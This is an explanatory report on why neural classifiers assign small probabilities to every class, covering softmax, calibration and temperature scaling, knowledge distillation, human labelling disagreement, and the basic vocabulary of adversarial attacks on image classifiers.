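# Residual class probabilities in neural classifiers and their role in adversarial attacks

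## Why does a classifier give every class some probability?

A neural classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph or an email, and picks a label for it from a list fixed before training. Most classifiers also assign a probability to every label on the list. These probabilities sum to one, so whatever the top label doesn't receive is divided among the others. If a photo app labels a picture "cat" with 99 per cent probability, the remaining 1 per cent is spread over all the other labels, including implausible ones such as "fire engine".

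In this report, *residual probabilities* are the probabilities of every class except the predicted one. Researchers call them non-target, non-maximal, incorrect-class or complement probabilities. The term *residual* here is unrelated to residual networks (ResNets), a family of network designs. The class with the largest residual probability is the *runner-up*. An attacker who wants the classifier to return a wrong label has to make one of the residual probabilities larger than all the other class probabilities, so they matter for security as well as statistics.

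### From scores to probabilities

Categories have no natural order, so designers give each class its own output rather than numbering the classes and having the classifier predict a number. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, uses the example of a retailer with ten types of clothing. If the types were numbered 1 to 10, a prediction of 5.5 would mean something halfway between a coat and a sandal. Designers write the correct answer in the same format as the outputs, as a row of zeros with a single 1 in the true class's position (a *one-hot* label). With the four classes cat, dog, fox and guacamole, the label for a cat is (1, 0, 0, 0).

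For each class the network computes a raw score, the *logit*. The last layer multiplies each feature that the earlier layers have extracted by a weight for that class, then adds up the products and a constant. The result can be any number, positive or negative. The *softmax* function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. For n classes with logits z₁ to zₙ, the probability of class i is

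pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Suppose that a photograph of a cat yields logits of 10, 5, 3 and −2.

| Class | Logit | Exponential of the logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 10 | 22,026.47 | 0.9924 |
| dog | 5 | 148.41 | 0.0067 |
| fox | 3 | 20.09 | 0.0009 |
| guacamole | −2 | 0.14 | 0.000006 |

The exponentials sum to about 22,195. The three residual probabilities total 0.0076, and dog, the second most likely class, accounts for nearly nine tenths of that.

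Softmax keeps the order of the logits, and the probabilities depend only on the differences between them. Raising a class's logit by 1 multiplies its probability relative to each other class by e. The logit for cat is 5 higher than the logit for dog, so cat is e⁵, or about 148, times as probable. It is 12 higher than the logit for guacamole, so cat is about 163,000 times as probable as guacamole. The *margin* is the predicted class's score minus the runner-up's, which here is 5 in logits. The prediction changes when the margin falls below zero.

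### Why no class reaches zero

Softmax gives every class a positive probability because the exponential of any finite number is positive. A logit of −2 gives 0.14 and a logit of −50 gives about 2 × 10⁻²², and dividing each exponential by the sum of them all keeps it positive. *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (Martins and Astudillo, 2016) lists this as a limitation for anyone who wants a short list of candidates. John Bridle, who brought the name softmax into machine learning in two 1989 conference papers, deliberately required the outputs to be positive and sum to one so that people could treat them as probabilities.

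Training does not drive the probabilities of the wrong classes to exactly zero, even though the one-hot label has zeros in their places. Training lowers a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the outputs fit the labels. The usual choice is *cross-entropy*, which for a one-hot label is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the correct class. In the example, the loss is 0.0076 if the label is cat, but it would be 5.0 if the label were dog and 12.0 if it were guacamole, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. If the output for the correct class were exactly zero, the loss would be infinite, as an older edition of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out.

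Each training step on the cat photograph raises the logit of cat and lowers the others. *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) explains that the step pushes each wrong class away in proportion to its current probability, so the push weakens as that probability falls. Dog therefore gets a push about 1,100 times as strong as guacamole does.

The loss also never stops pushing the logits apart. Doubling all the logits in the example, to 20, 10, 6 and −4, leaves the prediction unchanged but cuts the total residual probability from 0.0076 to about 0.00005, which lowers the loss. Doubling them again lowers it further. A loss of exactly zero would require cat's logit to be infinitely far above the others, which no finite weights can produce. *On Dissipativity of Cross-Entropy Loss in Training ResNets* (2024) proves that the loss can get arbitrarily close to zero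 but has no minimum. Dive into Deep Learning sets a version of this result as an exercise. Once a model classifies all its training examples correctly, scaling up its last layer always lowers the loss but never brings it to zero.

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) observed this in small networks in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*. After the networks had reached 100 per cent accuracy on their training data, the updates pointed largely in a direction that inflated the logits without changing the predictions. The networks were trained on toy tasks, mostly arithmetic modulo 113, which such networks memorise easily. When a network still gets some training examples wrong, inflating the logits lowers the loss less, because it also increases the loss on those examples.

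Many developers add *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights, which gives training a finite optimum. At that optimum, the wrong classes still have some probability. In *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) trained small networks on addition modulo 31 and measured the logit gap between the correct class and all the wrong ones combined. The gap kept growing without weight decay, but with weight decay and a common optimiser setting it levelled off near 18.4, which leaves the wrong classes a combined probability of about one in a hundred million.

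Zeros in displayed outputs come from rounding. Guacamole's 0.000006, for example, prints as 0.0000 at four decimal places. Rounding also happens during the computation. According to Barron and colleagues, standard code in 32-bit arithmetic rounds the top probability to exactly 1 once the gap passes about 16.6, while the wrong classes keep tiny positive values until the gap nears 88.

The drift towards infinity occurs only when the label names one class with certainty. If a blurry photo is a shirt with probability 0.6 and a T-shirt with probability 0.4, a classifier with only those two classes has the lowest expected loss when it outputs 0.6 and 0.4, as Dive into Deep Learning notes. Two logits about 0.41 apart produce these outputs. A *soft label*, which spreads its probability over several classes, also has a finite optimum if it gives every class some probability.

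### Functions that follow other rules

A classifier can give some classes a probability of exactly zero if softmax is replaced with a function such as Martins and Astudillo's *sparsemax*. Sparsemax treats the logits as a point and returns the nearest point whose coordinates are all zero or more and sum to one. It does this by subtracting a threshold from every logit and replacing negative results with zero, with the threshold set so that the outputs sum to one. For the cat photograph, the threshold is 9, which leaves cat with 1 and the other three classes with 0. If dog's logit were 9.5 instead of 5, the threshold would be 9.25, and the outputs would be 0.75 for cat, 0.25 for dog and 0 for the other two.

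Sparsemax needs its own loss because cross-entropy is infinite when the correct class has a probability of zero. Martins and Astudillo designed a loss that reaches exactly zero once the correct class's logit is at least one unit higher than every other logit. Using sparsemax with this loss removes both causes of residual probabilities, because the outputs can be zero and training can produce those zeros with finite weights.

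To avoid rounding errors, Prieto and colleagues proposed *StableMax*, which replaces softmax's exponential with a function that changes far more slowly (x + 1 for a logit x of zero or more, 1/(1 − x) for a negative one). Every class still gets a positive probability, and unlikely classes get much larger probabilities than under softmax.

A classifier's outputs don't have to sum to one. A *sigmoid* converts each logit z separately into a number between 0 and 1, using the formula 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Like a softmax, it never outputs exactly zero. *Dive into Deep Learning* recommends one sigmoid per tag when several tags can apply to the same input, such as a photo of a cat and a dog. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant disease classifiers, tried five independent sigmoids in place of a softmax so that a high value for one class would not force the others down.

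| Class (logit) | Softmax | StableMax | Sparsemax | Separate sigmoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat (10) | 0.9924 | 0.5156 | 1 | 0.99995 |
| dog (5) | 0.0067 | 0.2813 | 0 | 0.9933 |
| fox (3) | 0.0009 | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.9526 |
| guacamole (−2) | 0.000006 | 0.0156 | 0 | 0.1192 |

The comparison is a little unfair, because a network trained with a different function would have learned to produce different logits. Still, the probability of guacamole for this picture ranges from zero to more than 1 per cent across the three functions whose outputs sum to one. The size of a residual probability therefore depends on the function the designers chose as well as on the photograph.

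### Shares of a fixed list

Softmax probabilities are shares among the listed classes and mean nothing apart from the list. Strike cat from the four labels and leave the other logits as they are, and the same photograph becomes a dog with probability 0.88, a fox with 0.12 and guacamole with 0.0008. (Whether such figures match how often the labels are right is a separate matter, *calibration*.)

Softmax probabilities also don't reflect how strong the evidence is overall. Subtracting 12 from every logit in the example gives −2, −7, −9 and −14. Softmax still returns the same four probabilities, with cat at 0.9924, because the differences between the logits have not changed. Separate sigmoids would return 0.12 for cat and less than 0.001 for each of the others.

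A classifier shown a tractor must still divide all of the probability among cat, dog, fox and guacamole, because it has no output for tractors or for "none of these". *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, describes this as a general feature of traditional classification, which has to place every input in one of the classes from training. A common remedy was to reject any input whose top probability fell below a threshold, on the assumption that unfamiliar inputs would score low. The shifted logits show how this can fail. If the tractor produced logits of −2, −7, −9 and −14, it would pass the threshold as a cat, with a probability of 99 per cent.

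*Open set recognition* aims to build classifiers that classify familiar inputs and reject the rest. One method, OpenMax, replaces the softmax layer with a version that moves probability to an added "unknown" class when an input looks unlike the training data. *OSR* (2026), a paper on removing labels from trained classifiers, briefly describes OpenMax. In the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) says that a model should be able to signal "I don't know", and that most models in practical use cannot.

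### The vocabulary of attacks

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a classifier mislabels it. For example, a classifier might label a photograph of a cat "dog" after someone adds a speckle too faint for viewers to notice. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, categorizes making such inputs as *evasion*, which happens after training. Tampering with the training data or the model during training is *poisoning*.

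The alteration has to be small, because an attacker who pasted a dog over the cat would get the label "dog", and that label would be correct. The *perturbation budget*, often written as epsilon, is the largest change an attack is allowed to make. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a cap on the distance between the altered input and the original. This distance can be measured in several ways. If it is the largest change to any single pixel, a budget of 8 brightness steps out of 255 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to 8 steps. If it is the number of changed pixels, a budget of ten lets the attacker change up to ten pixels by any amount.

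An *untargeted* attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a *targeted* attack succeeds only if it outputs a particular wrong label. An untargeted attack is enough to evade a face-recognition camera, but unlocking a colleague's phone requires a targeted one, because the phone must identify the attacker as that colleague. With the cat photograph, an untargeted attack succeeds as soon as any class overtakes cat, and the closest is dog, 5 logit units behind. A targeted attack on guacamole has to make up 12 units on cat and also pass dog and fox. These gaps alone do not determine how much the picture must change in either attack, because logit units do not measure changes to the picture.

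The attacker's access to the classifier matters as much as the attacker's aim. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute how each pixel affects each logit. Anyone who has downloaded a freely published classifier can do this. NIST also includes knowledge of any defences in the white-box setting, and an attack that uses this knowledge is *adaptive*.

The other two levels are both *black-box*, meaning the attacker can submit inputs and read the replies but cannot look inside the model. In a *score-based* attack, the replies include the logits or the probabilities. For example, an online tagging service might return "cat 99.24%, dog 0.67%, fox 0.09%" for an uploaded photo. The attacker can change the photo slightly, upload it again and check whether the probability of "dog" rose. Each upload is a *query*, and Javeri and colleagues treat the permitted number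 of queries as a second budget, in addition to the perturbation budget.

In a *label-only* attack, which many papers call decision-based or hard-label, the attacker sees only the predicted label. A spammer who sends test messages to their own account is in roughly this position, since they learn only whether each message landed in the inbox or the junk folder. If a change to the cat photograph raised the probability of dog from 0.0067 to 0.4 but left cat as the most likely class, the classifier would still return "cat". The attacker would learn of any progress only when the label changed.

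## What do the small probabilities tell us?

The classifier gave the cat photograph a probability of 0.0067 for dog. That number could be a frequency, meaning that about 67 of every 10,000 photographs with this score are dogs. It could measure resemblance, meaning that the photograph looks more like a dog than like a fox or a bowl of guacamole. Or it could mostly reflect the size of the network's logits, in which case longer training might have lowered it to 0.00005 without teaching the network anything new about dogs. These interpretations can all be partly true, and researchers have tested each of them.

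### Probabilities as frequencies

A classifier is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often the corresponding labels are right. For example, if it makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each, 80 should be correct (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*). *Confidence* here is the top probability, which equals one minus the sum of the residual probabilities.

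The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Researchers sort a classifier's test predictions into bins by confidence, often 15 of them. For each bin, they find the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct predictions. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it. Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 predictions, which fall into two bins. The first bin has 600 predictions with an average confidence of 0.95, and 90 per cent of them are correct. The second has 400 with an average confidence of 0.70, and 60 per cent of them are correct. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07, or 7 per cent.

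Guo and colleagues found that most networks of their time were overconfident. A 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, had an ECE of 16.53 per cent. They attributed the overconfidence to logits that kept growing late in training. In one run, the error on test images fell from 29 to 27 per cent, but the network's probabilities for the same images became less accurate, as measured by cross-entropy.

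ECE uses only the top probability. Suppose we swap two of the probabilities for the cat photograph, so that guacamole gets 0.0067 and dog gets 0.000006. The label is still cat and the confidence is still 0.9924, so neither the accuracy nor the ECE changes. Shuffling the residual probabilities of every photograph in the test set wouldn't change them either. A low ECE means that the residual probabilities add up to about the right total on average, but it doesn't measure how that total is divided.

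Stricter definitions of calibration also cover how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. Under *class-wise* calibration, about 0.67 per cent of the photographs that score 0.0067 for dog should be dogs. *Post-hoc Calibration of Neural Networks by g-Layers* (2020) defines calibration by rank, so that a runner-up with a probability of 0.2 should be the right answer 20 per cent of the time. The strictest definition requires all the probabilities to be right jointly. Valdenegro-Toro ranks top-label calibration as the weakest of these definitions and the easiest to satisfy.

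Researchers can check dog's 0.0067 by counting, but this is impractical for the very smallest probabilities. If guacamole's 0.000006 were accurate, they would need about 164,000 photographs with that score to expect one bowl of guacamole among them. The CIFAR-100 test set has only 10,000 images.

### Temperature scaling

The most popular fix for poor calibration is *temperature scaling*, which divides every logit by the same positive number, the temperature T, before applying softmax. The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labelled examples that the network did not train on. A temperature above 1 spreads the probability out, and one below 1 concentrates it on the top class. The results for the cat photograph are as follows.

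| Class (logit) | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 4 | T = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat (10) | 0.9924 | 0.8971 | 0.6622 | 0.3298 |
| dog (5) | 0.0067 | 0.0736 | 0.1897 | 0.2568 |
| fox (3) | 0.0009 | 0.0271 | 0.1151 | 0.2324 |
| guacamole (−2) | 0.000006 | 0.0022 | 0.0330 | 0.1810 |

At temperature 2, the same network still labels the same photograph a cat, but the probability of guacamole rises from 0.000006 to about 0.0022, a factor of roughly 365. Temperature scaling cannot affect accuracy because the order of the classes stays the same at every temperature. It reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of Guo and colleagues' 110-layer network from 16.53 to 1.26 per cent.

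Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling of the logits guaranteed to preserve every predicted label. They also show that it can be done without the logits, by raising each probability to the power 1/T (for T = 2, taking its square root) and dividing by the new total. Anyone who receives a classifier's probabilities can therefore apply any temperature, as long as rounding has not turned the small probabilities into zeros.

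The method fails when the network makes no mistakes on the held-out examples. The cross-entropy then keeps falling as T approaches zero, so the fitted temperature pushes every prediction towards certainty. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 as a simple safeguard against held-out sets that are too small.

A single temperature also can't correct how probability is divided among the wrong classes. If dog's probability is too low and fox's is too high, every step to the right in the table raises both. *Vector scaling* is more flexible because it gives each class its own factor. Guo and colleagues found that the fitted factors were nearly equal, so vector scaling hardly differed from temperature scaling, but they were measuring ECE. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) cites work in which temperature scaling did better on the top label and vector scaling did better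 class by class. A developer who selects a method by its ECE may therefore get worse residual probabilities.

### Calibration of newer models

Image classifiers are no longer typically overconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared older and newer networks on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes. The newer ConvNeXt classified 86.2 per cent of the images correctly but had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, because its confidence was too low. An older Vision Transformer classified only 81.8 per cent correctly but had a better ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the Vision Transformer. In an underconfident network, the residual probabilities are too large in total, so the correction has to shrink them.

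A classifier is calibrated for a particular kind of input, so a temperature that suits clean photographs may be wrong for corrupted ones. Hekler and colleagues tested the networks on ImageNet photographs with artificial corruptions at five levels of severity. For EVA, another newer network, temperature scaling raised the ECE by 0.018 at the fourth level and by 0.034 at the fifth. Corruption tends to reduce accuracy more than confidence, and the network's original underconfidence had partly offset this.

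Language models have a similar problem after their initial training. In their review of earlier work, Mattei and Loureiro say that these models are fairly well calibrated at first, but that step-by-step reasoning and fine-tuning by reinforcement learning can both worsen their calibration. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) studied how confident models that read images say they are, which is separate from their softmax probabilities. Most of the models it tested were overconfident, but OpenAI's o3 was well calibrated on every task.

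### Labels that people dispute

Counting how often a label is right assumes that each input has one right label. If 70 of 100 people call a blurry picture a cat and 30 call it a dog, researchers usually record only the majority label, "cat". A classifier that answers "cat" with 99 per cent confidence then looks well calibrated, although 30 of the 100 people disagreed with that label.

Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, measured the effect on CIFAR-10H, which has about 51 human labels for each of 10,000 small photographs in ten classes. They fitted one temperature to the majority labels and another to the full spread of human labels, then scored both against labels drawn at random from the human answers. For a ResNet-50 network, fitting to the majority labels gave a temperature of 2.03 and an ECE of 4.29 per cent, hardly better than 4.97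 per cent without scaling. Fitting to the full spread gave a temperature of 3.18 and an ECE of 1.51 per cent. Fitting to one randomly chosen human label per photograph worked almost as well, with an ECE of 1.53 per cent, so the improvement doesn't depend on collecting 51 labels per photograph.

The errors were larger on ChaosNLI, where 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The language model RoBERTa-Large had an ECE of 10.55 per cent after temperature scaling on majority labels, compared with 3.22 per cent after scaling on the full spread of judgments. Tao and colleagues also report gains on two sets of skin images, but they had to simulate the disagreement among dermatologists.

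Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, used the same two collections of human labels and the *Brier score*, which adds up the squared differences, across all classes, between the classifier's probabilities and the shares of people who chose each label. In all nine combinations of model and data, a temperature fitted to majority labels gave a worse score than one fitted to the human shares. This was expected, because Dogah chose the second temperature by minimising the same score on half of the human-labelled data, then tested both temperatures on the other half. The size of the gap is therefore more informative than its direction. It averaged 0.003 for photographs and 0.079 for sentences. The largest gap, 0.134, came from a group of models that were right only about half the time on a three-way choice, and Dogah treats that group's results with caution.

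For photographs, then, a better temperature barely changes the Brier score. In Tao and colleagues' results, the score for ResNet-50 improved only from 0.112 to 0.110, but its cross-entropy against the human labels fell by about a fifth, from 0.363 to 0.293. The two measures differ in how they treat small probabilities. Raising guacamole from 0.000006 to 0.0022 changes its squared difference very little, but if someone labels the picture guacamole, the cross-entropy loss for that label drops from 12.0 to 6.1. Whether the small probabilities count as accurate therefore depends on how heavily the chosen measure penalises the model when someone picks a label it considered very unlikely.

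### Resemblance between classes

The argument that residual probabilities reflect how much an input resembles other classes comes mainly from *knowledge distillation*, which trains a small network, the *student*, to imitate a larger one, the *teacher*. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean observed that some wrong classes get much larger probabilities than others (*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, 2015). A picture of a BMW is very unlikely to be mistaken for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still far more likely than mistaking it for a carrot. One handwritten 2 might get a probability of one in a million for 3 and one in a billion for 7, while another might get the reverse. The small probabilities indicate which 2s look like 3s and which look like 7s. Researchers call this information *dark knowledge*.

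To distil a network, the developer runs the teacher on a set of inputs at a high temperature and records all its probabilities. These become soft labels for the student, which trains on the same inputs at the same temperature, often with some training on the true labels as well. After training, the student runs at temperature 1. The high temperature gives the small probabilities more weight in training. For the cat photograph, it raises the three wrong classes' share of the soft label from less than 1 per cent at temperature 1 to two thirds at temperature 20. At temperature 1, the student could get those classes wrong with little increase in its loss.

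Hinton and colleagues used a large network's probabilities to help train a smaller one on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images. The large network made 67 test errors. The smaller one made 146 when it trained only on ordinary labels and 74 when it also learned to match the large network's probabilities at temperature 20.

The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student made 206 errors on the test set, including 133 on the 1,010 threes, mostly because it had learned too low a constant for that class. After the researchers raised this constant to the value that worked best on the test set, the student classified 98.6 per cent of the threes correctly. Its information about 3s had come from the probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits.

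In *What Do Students Learn?*, Kang and Kim (2026) averaged a large teacher network's probabilities over all the test images of each CIFAR-100 class and compared them with the errors of a smaller network trained without the teacher. Leaving out the correct class, the two sets of numbers had a correlation of 0.85, so classes that got more residual probability from the teacher tended to attract more errors from the smaller network. The amounts matched less well, scoring 0.38 on a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1. These are averages over whole classes, so they don't show that the residual probabilities for any single photograph are reliable.

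### How much of the benefit comes from resemblance

Soft labels could also help a student by discouraging extreme confidence, which can reduce overfitting even if the probabilities carry no information about which classes are alike. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization* (2019) tested this with an artificial teacher whose soft labels contained no such information. Students did about as well with it as with ordinary distillation. Better accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence of dark knowledge, although this result doesn't explain how a student could recognise a digit missing from its training data.

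*ADS-C* (2026), a paper on preventing outsiders from copying a classifier through its replies, suggests that soft labels do more than discourage confidence, because two teachers with the same median confidence had opposite effects on their copies. On CIFAR-100, a temperature of 4 gave the teacher a median confidence of 0.42, and the copy's accuracy rose by 4.7 percentage points. On the ten-class CIFAR-10, reaching the same median confidence took a temperature of 10, and the copy's accuracy fell by 5.2 points. The paper attributes the difference to how much usable structure each teacher's residual probabilities contain. However, the comparison is confounded because CIFAR-10 has ten times as many training images per class, so the copy may have needed less help.

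Soft labels also contain information beyond the resemblance between classes. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) randomly assigned points on a plane to three classes, so that there was no pattern to learn, and trained a teacher until it had memorised every label. They then trained students on the teacher's soft labels for 60 per cent of the points. On the unseen 40 per cent, these students matched the random labels about half the time, while students trained on the plain labels did so about 30 per cent of the time, roughly the rate expected from guessing. The soft labels therefore contained information about the shape of the function the teacher had learned, including parts that were pure memorisation.

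*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes an experiment by Cloud and colleagues in which the teacher classified handwritten digits but had three extra outputs that stood for no digit. A student that learned only from those three outputs classified more than half of the test digits correctly.

Language models offer a test on a much larger scale. At each step, a language model acts as a classifier whose classes are *tokens* (words or pieces of words), of which there may be more than 100,000. To save storage, developers who distil these models usually keep only the teacher's largest probabilities and rescale them to sum to one. Researchers disagree about whether this does harm. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that keeping the top 128 of 32,768 probabilities raised the student's cross-entropy by 0.11. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *The Gradient That Top-k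 Distillation Never Computes*, list several studies that found the practice harmless or helpful. They also cite one in which the discarded tokens held only 0.01 per cent of the probability but included tokens critical to a model's use of tools.

Khanbayov and Kurban show that training on a shortened list does not stop a student from assigning probability to the classes left out. Suppose the cat photograph's soft label keeps only cat and dog, rescaled to 0.9933 and 0.0067. A student that gives cat 0.4966, dog 0.0034, fox 0.3 and guacamole 0.2 has the same ratio of cat to dog, so its loss on the shortened list is zero. When they distilled one Llama language model into a smaller one using the top 256 tokens, the teacher gave 2.2 per cent of its probability to the other tokens and the student gave them 7.8 per cent. A student trained on the full list gave them 4.7 per cent. Still, the practical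 effect in their experiments was smaller than that of choosing a different pair of models.

### The size of the logits

Hinton and colleagues questioned how much the lowest scores mean. Training has little effect on the logit of a class that already has almost no probability, so the exact value of a very negative logit could be mostly noise. When they shrank the student to 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked better than higher ones. They took this to suggest that a small student can gain from ignoring the most negative logits. By the same reasoning, the gap between dog and guacamole probably reflects something the network has learned, while the gap between guacamole and some equally absurd class may not.

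Softmax can also hide how large the logits are. In *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018) took a photograph that a ResNet-50 network classified as an arctic fox and made three altered versions that the network labelled "radio" with a confidence of 1. The three softmax outputs were identical because the residual probabilities had all been rounded to zero, but the top logits were about 100, 500 and 4,000. All three were well above the highest logit for any class among the genuine photographs in the ImageNet validation set, which was about 52.

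Conversely, an image can look like a close call when its logits are extreme. Ozbulak and colleagues altered images to raise the logits of two classes together. Both logits kept climbing, but the confidence stayed near 0.6 because the two increases offset each other. As the logits climbed, the images became more likely to fool a second network. Someone reading only the probabilities would have seen an uncertain prediction and missed the rise in the logits. The researchers set no perturbation budget in these experiments, so the results show that softmax can hide extreme logits, but not whether an attacker could make such changes unnoticed.

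Even so, the total residual probability is useful for comparing one prediction with another. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that classifiers' average confidence in their wrong predictions was 86 per cent on MNIST, 80 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 66 per cent on CIFAR-100. An MNIST classifier also classified random noise with an average confidence of 91 per cent. High confidence alone was therefore a poor guarantee that a prediction was correct.

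Wrong predictions could have high confidence, but correct ones usually had higher. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured this with AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The scores were 97 per cent on MNIST, 93 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 87 per cent on CIFAR-100. A developer could therefore catch many of the errors by sending the least confident predictions to a person for checking, even without knowing how often predictions at a given confidence are right.

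Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and Weyde (2025), in *Explorations of the Softmax Space*, use the whole list of probabilities for the same purpose. For each class they average the probabilities over all correct predictions, and they pass a new input to a person if its probabilities are too far from the average for its predicted class. In one example, a handwritten 6 got 0.495 for "6" and 0.491 for "5", and its probabilities were almost equally far from the averages for both digits. They acknowledge that the probabilities alone already showed that this prediction was uncertain.

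## How do people's category judgements differ from a classifier's scores?

A person asked what is in the cat photograph will say "cat", without adding 0.67 per cent for dog. That one-word answer hides any hesitation that came before it, so it does not show that people categorise in an all-or-nothing way and classifiers in degrees. Researchers measure the hesitation either by collecting one answer each from many people and calculating the share who chose each label, or by asking individuals how sure they are. Both methods produce numbers that resemble a softmax output, but the numbers mean different things.

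### What a pool of answers can show

A classifier's probabilities come from one system processing a picture once, while pooled human answers come from many people who each gave a single label. If 46 of 51 people call a blurry animal a cat and 5 call it a dog, all 51 may have been unsure, with their guesses tending towards cat, or 46 may have been certain it was a cat and 5 certain it was a dog. Both cases produce the same shares, so the shares measure disagreement within the group, not any one person's doubt.

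The best-known pool of this kind is CIFAR-10H, the set of human labels that Tao and colleagues and Dogah used to test temperature scaling. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) describes how the researchers built it. They recruited 2,571 people online, and each person sorted 200 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 test set into ten categories (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship or truck). The researchers removed 14 people who failed checks with obvious pictures, which left 511,400 answers, or about 51 per photograph. An earlier one-page account, *Human uncertainty improves object classification* (Peterson, Battleday and Griffiths, 2019), calls the resulting labels "guess proportions for each class".

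A pool of 51 answers is too small to check most residual probabilities. The smallest nonzero share is one vote, or about 2 per cent. If each person had a 0.67 per cent chance of answering "dog", there would be a 71 per cent chance that nobody did. A label with no votes could have a true share of anything from zero to nearly 6 per cent. Researchers can therefore use CIFAR-10H to check whether a classifier's second-ranked label is also the one that people confuse with the right label, but not whether 0.000006 is a sensible probability for guacamole.

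Single votes are also hard to interpret. *Human-in-the-loop* (2023) gives the example of a frog that two annotators labelled a horse or a deer. They may have seen something deer-like in a picture only 32 pixels wide, or clicked the wrong button.

Published figures on how often people agree are hard to reconcile. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) reports that more than 80 per cent of CIFAR-10H photographs have a unanimous label. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports the same figure for photographs with a label uncertainty score below 0.1, which can include nearly unanimous ones. Peterson and colleagues found most of the human uncertainty in about 30 per cent of the photographs. If more than 80 per cent were strictly unanimous, all of the disagreement would be in less than 20 per cent. The looser standard fits the 30 per cent figure better, so a cautious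 reading is that people agree or almost agree on 70 to 80 per cent of the photographs.

Agreement on the remaining photographs varies widely. On average, 95 per cent of people chose a photograph's official label, but for individual photographs this ranged from 9 to 100 per cent. *Human-in-the-loop* includes an example of a deer that the annotators failed to identify, with votes scattered over many labels. *CROWDLAB* (2022), a paper on combining the answers of several annotators, calls the overall agreement unrealistically high for a typical labelling project, because the pictures are easy and few projects can afford 50 answers per picture.

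### Typical members and the choice rule

Eleanor Rosch's experiments in the 1970s gave evidence that categories are graded, with people rating some members as better examples than others. They consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for instance, and are quicker to confirm that a robin is a bird. But typicality differs from probability, since someone can rate a penguin as a poor example of a bird while being certain that it is one.

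Psychologists also have a standard formula for turning degrees of similarity into choices, and it has the same form as softmax. The *Luce–Shepard choice rule*, named after R. Duncan Luce and Roger Shepard, gives the probability that a person will choose category i as

pᵢ = Sᵢ^γ / (S₁^γ + S₂^γ + … + Sₙ^γ)

Here Sᵢ is the similarity between the object and category i, and γ (gamma) controls how consistently people choose the most similar category. When γ is near zero they choose at random, and when it is very large they always choose the closest match.

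*Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) makes the common assumption that similarity shrinks exponentially with distance, Sᵢ = exp(−dᵢ). Each term in the formula then becomes exp(−γdᵢ), and the rule is a softmax with −γdᵢ as the logit. Suppose a picture lies at distances of 1, 3 and 4 from a person's ideas of a cat, a dog and a fox. With γ = 1, the rule predicts that the person will answer "cat" 84 per cent of the time, "dog" 11 per cent and "fox" 4 per cent. With γ = 2, the figures are 98, 1.8 and 0.2 per cent. Raising γ has the same effect as lowering a classifier's temperature.

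Battleday and colleagues fitted this rule to the CIFAR-10H answers. They compared *prototype* models, which measure the distance from a picture to the average member of each category, with *exemplar* models, which compare the picture with every stored member. Exemplar models had usually done better in laboratory studies with simple artificial shapes, but prototype models did better on these photographs.

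The rule predicted people's choices well when the distances came from the internal features of two networks trained to classify CIFAR-10 pictures, but poorly when they came from hand-designed features or the features of a network trained without labels. A formula like softmax can therefore describe how a crowd's answers divide among ten labels if the distances come from a trained classifier. This makes it hard to argue that human categorisation is all-or-nothing, but it does not mean that any one person works out ten similarities and divides each by their total.

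### Do people and classifiers hesitate over the same pictures?

A classifier's scores can differ from people's category judgements even when both follow the same formula. Peterson and colleagues compared eight networks, all trained on ordinary one-hot labels, with the share of people who chose each category in CIFAR-10H. The networks' cross-entropy against those shares ranged from 0.46 to 0.82. Even a network that matched the human shares exactly would have a cross-entropy above zero, because the shares themselves contain uncertainty.

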